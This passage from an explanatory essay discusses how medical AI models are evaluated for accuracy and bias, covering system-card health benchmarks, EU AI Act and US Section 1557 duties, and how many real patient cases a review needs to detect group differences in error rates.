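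OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a separate chapter on health, with results for HealthBench and for mental-health conversations with simulated users. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, adds the MentalHealthBench test. Simulated users let a company test thousands of conversations without putting anyone at risk, but Bean and colleagues' results are a reason to check simulated users against real people.

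Published scores can also change. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing GPT-6 Astra's card, OpenAI corrected the model's HealthBench values because it had set up the evaluation wrongly.

A buyer also needs to know what score would be too low. Anthropic reports its BBQ results without a pass mark, so even a bad score would have no agreed consequence. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about a much more prominent part of the card for Anthropic's next model, released in November. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its next threshold for biological risk, and Mowshowitz asks what result would have counted as crossing it.

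### Accuracy and bias as separate legal duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats accuracy and bias separately. The systems it classifies as high-risk include those that sort emergency patients by urgency and those that help judges interpret facts and apply the law. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. Providers must state this level, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use.

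Article 10 requires the provider to examine the data used to train and test the system for biases that could harm people's health or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The provider must also take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. It can't meet this duty by showing that the system is highly accurate.

The two duties overlap in the technical documentation, which must give the system's accuracy both overall and for the specific groups it is meant to serve. These figures would reveal a difference in accuracy between groups, but not opposite errors that cancel out. The Act sets no maximum difference and does not prescribe a counterfactual test.

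In 2026, the EU postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

A general-purpose chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. Its maker has separate duties under the Act, and a company that turns the chatbot into a triage system can take on the duties of a high-risk provider. That company would then need evidence about accuracy and bias in triage, and HealthBench and BBQ scores would be poor substitutes.

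In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applied this explicitly to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI as well as simpler formulas and flowcharts. As issued, the rule gave hospitals and other covered organisations until May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They then had to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

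The rule does not exempt accurate tools. But its wording suits a formula that takes the patient's race as an input better than a language model that reads a whole medical note. The note may state the patient's sex and imply their ethnicity without either being a separate input. Typing errors and an unsure tone can also change a model's output, as Gourabathina and colleagues found, and a hospital that searched only for demographic inputs would overlook them.

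### How many real cases a check needs

The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. One sensible way to introduce a medical model is to have physicians review all its decisions at first and fewer later. This can catch dangerous errors early, but it is much less likely to reveal a difference between demographic groups.

Suppose a model makes a serious error for 4% of men and 8% of women, and half the patients are women. In the first 100 patients, physicians would find, on average, two errors for men and four for women, a difference that could easily be chance. After 500 patients, the averages would be 10 and 20, and a standard statistical test would still miss the difference slightly more than half the time. Physicians would need about 1,100 patients for an 80% chance of detecting it. They would need about 3,000 if the model instead had twice the error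 rate for a minority that made up a tenth of patients.

If physicians relaxed their review after a few hundred satisfactory decisions, they could approve a model that made twice as many serious errors for one group as for another. To detect the difference, they would need to record each patient's group, which an ordinary check of prescriptions or triage decisions does not require.

A counterfactual test avoids part of this problem because it can present thousands of cases in both versions before any patient depends on the answer. It can't replace the review, since it leaves out how real patients describe their symptoms and whether they act on the advice.
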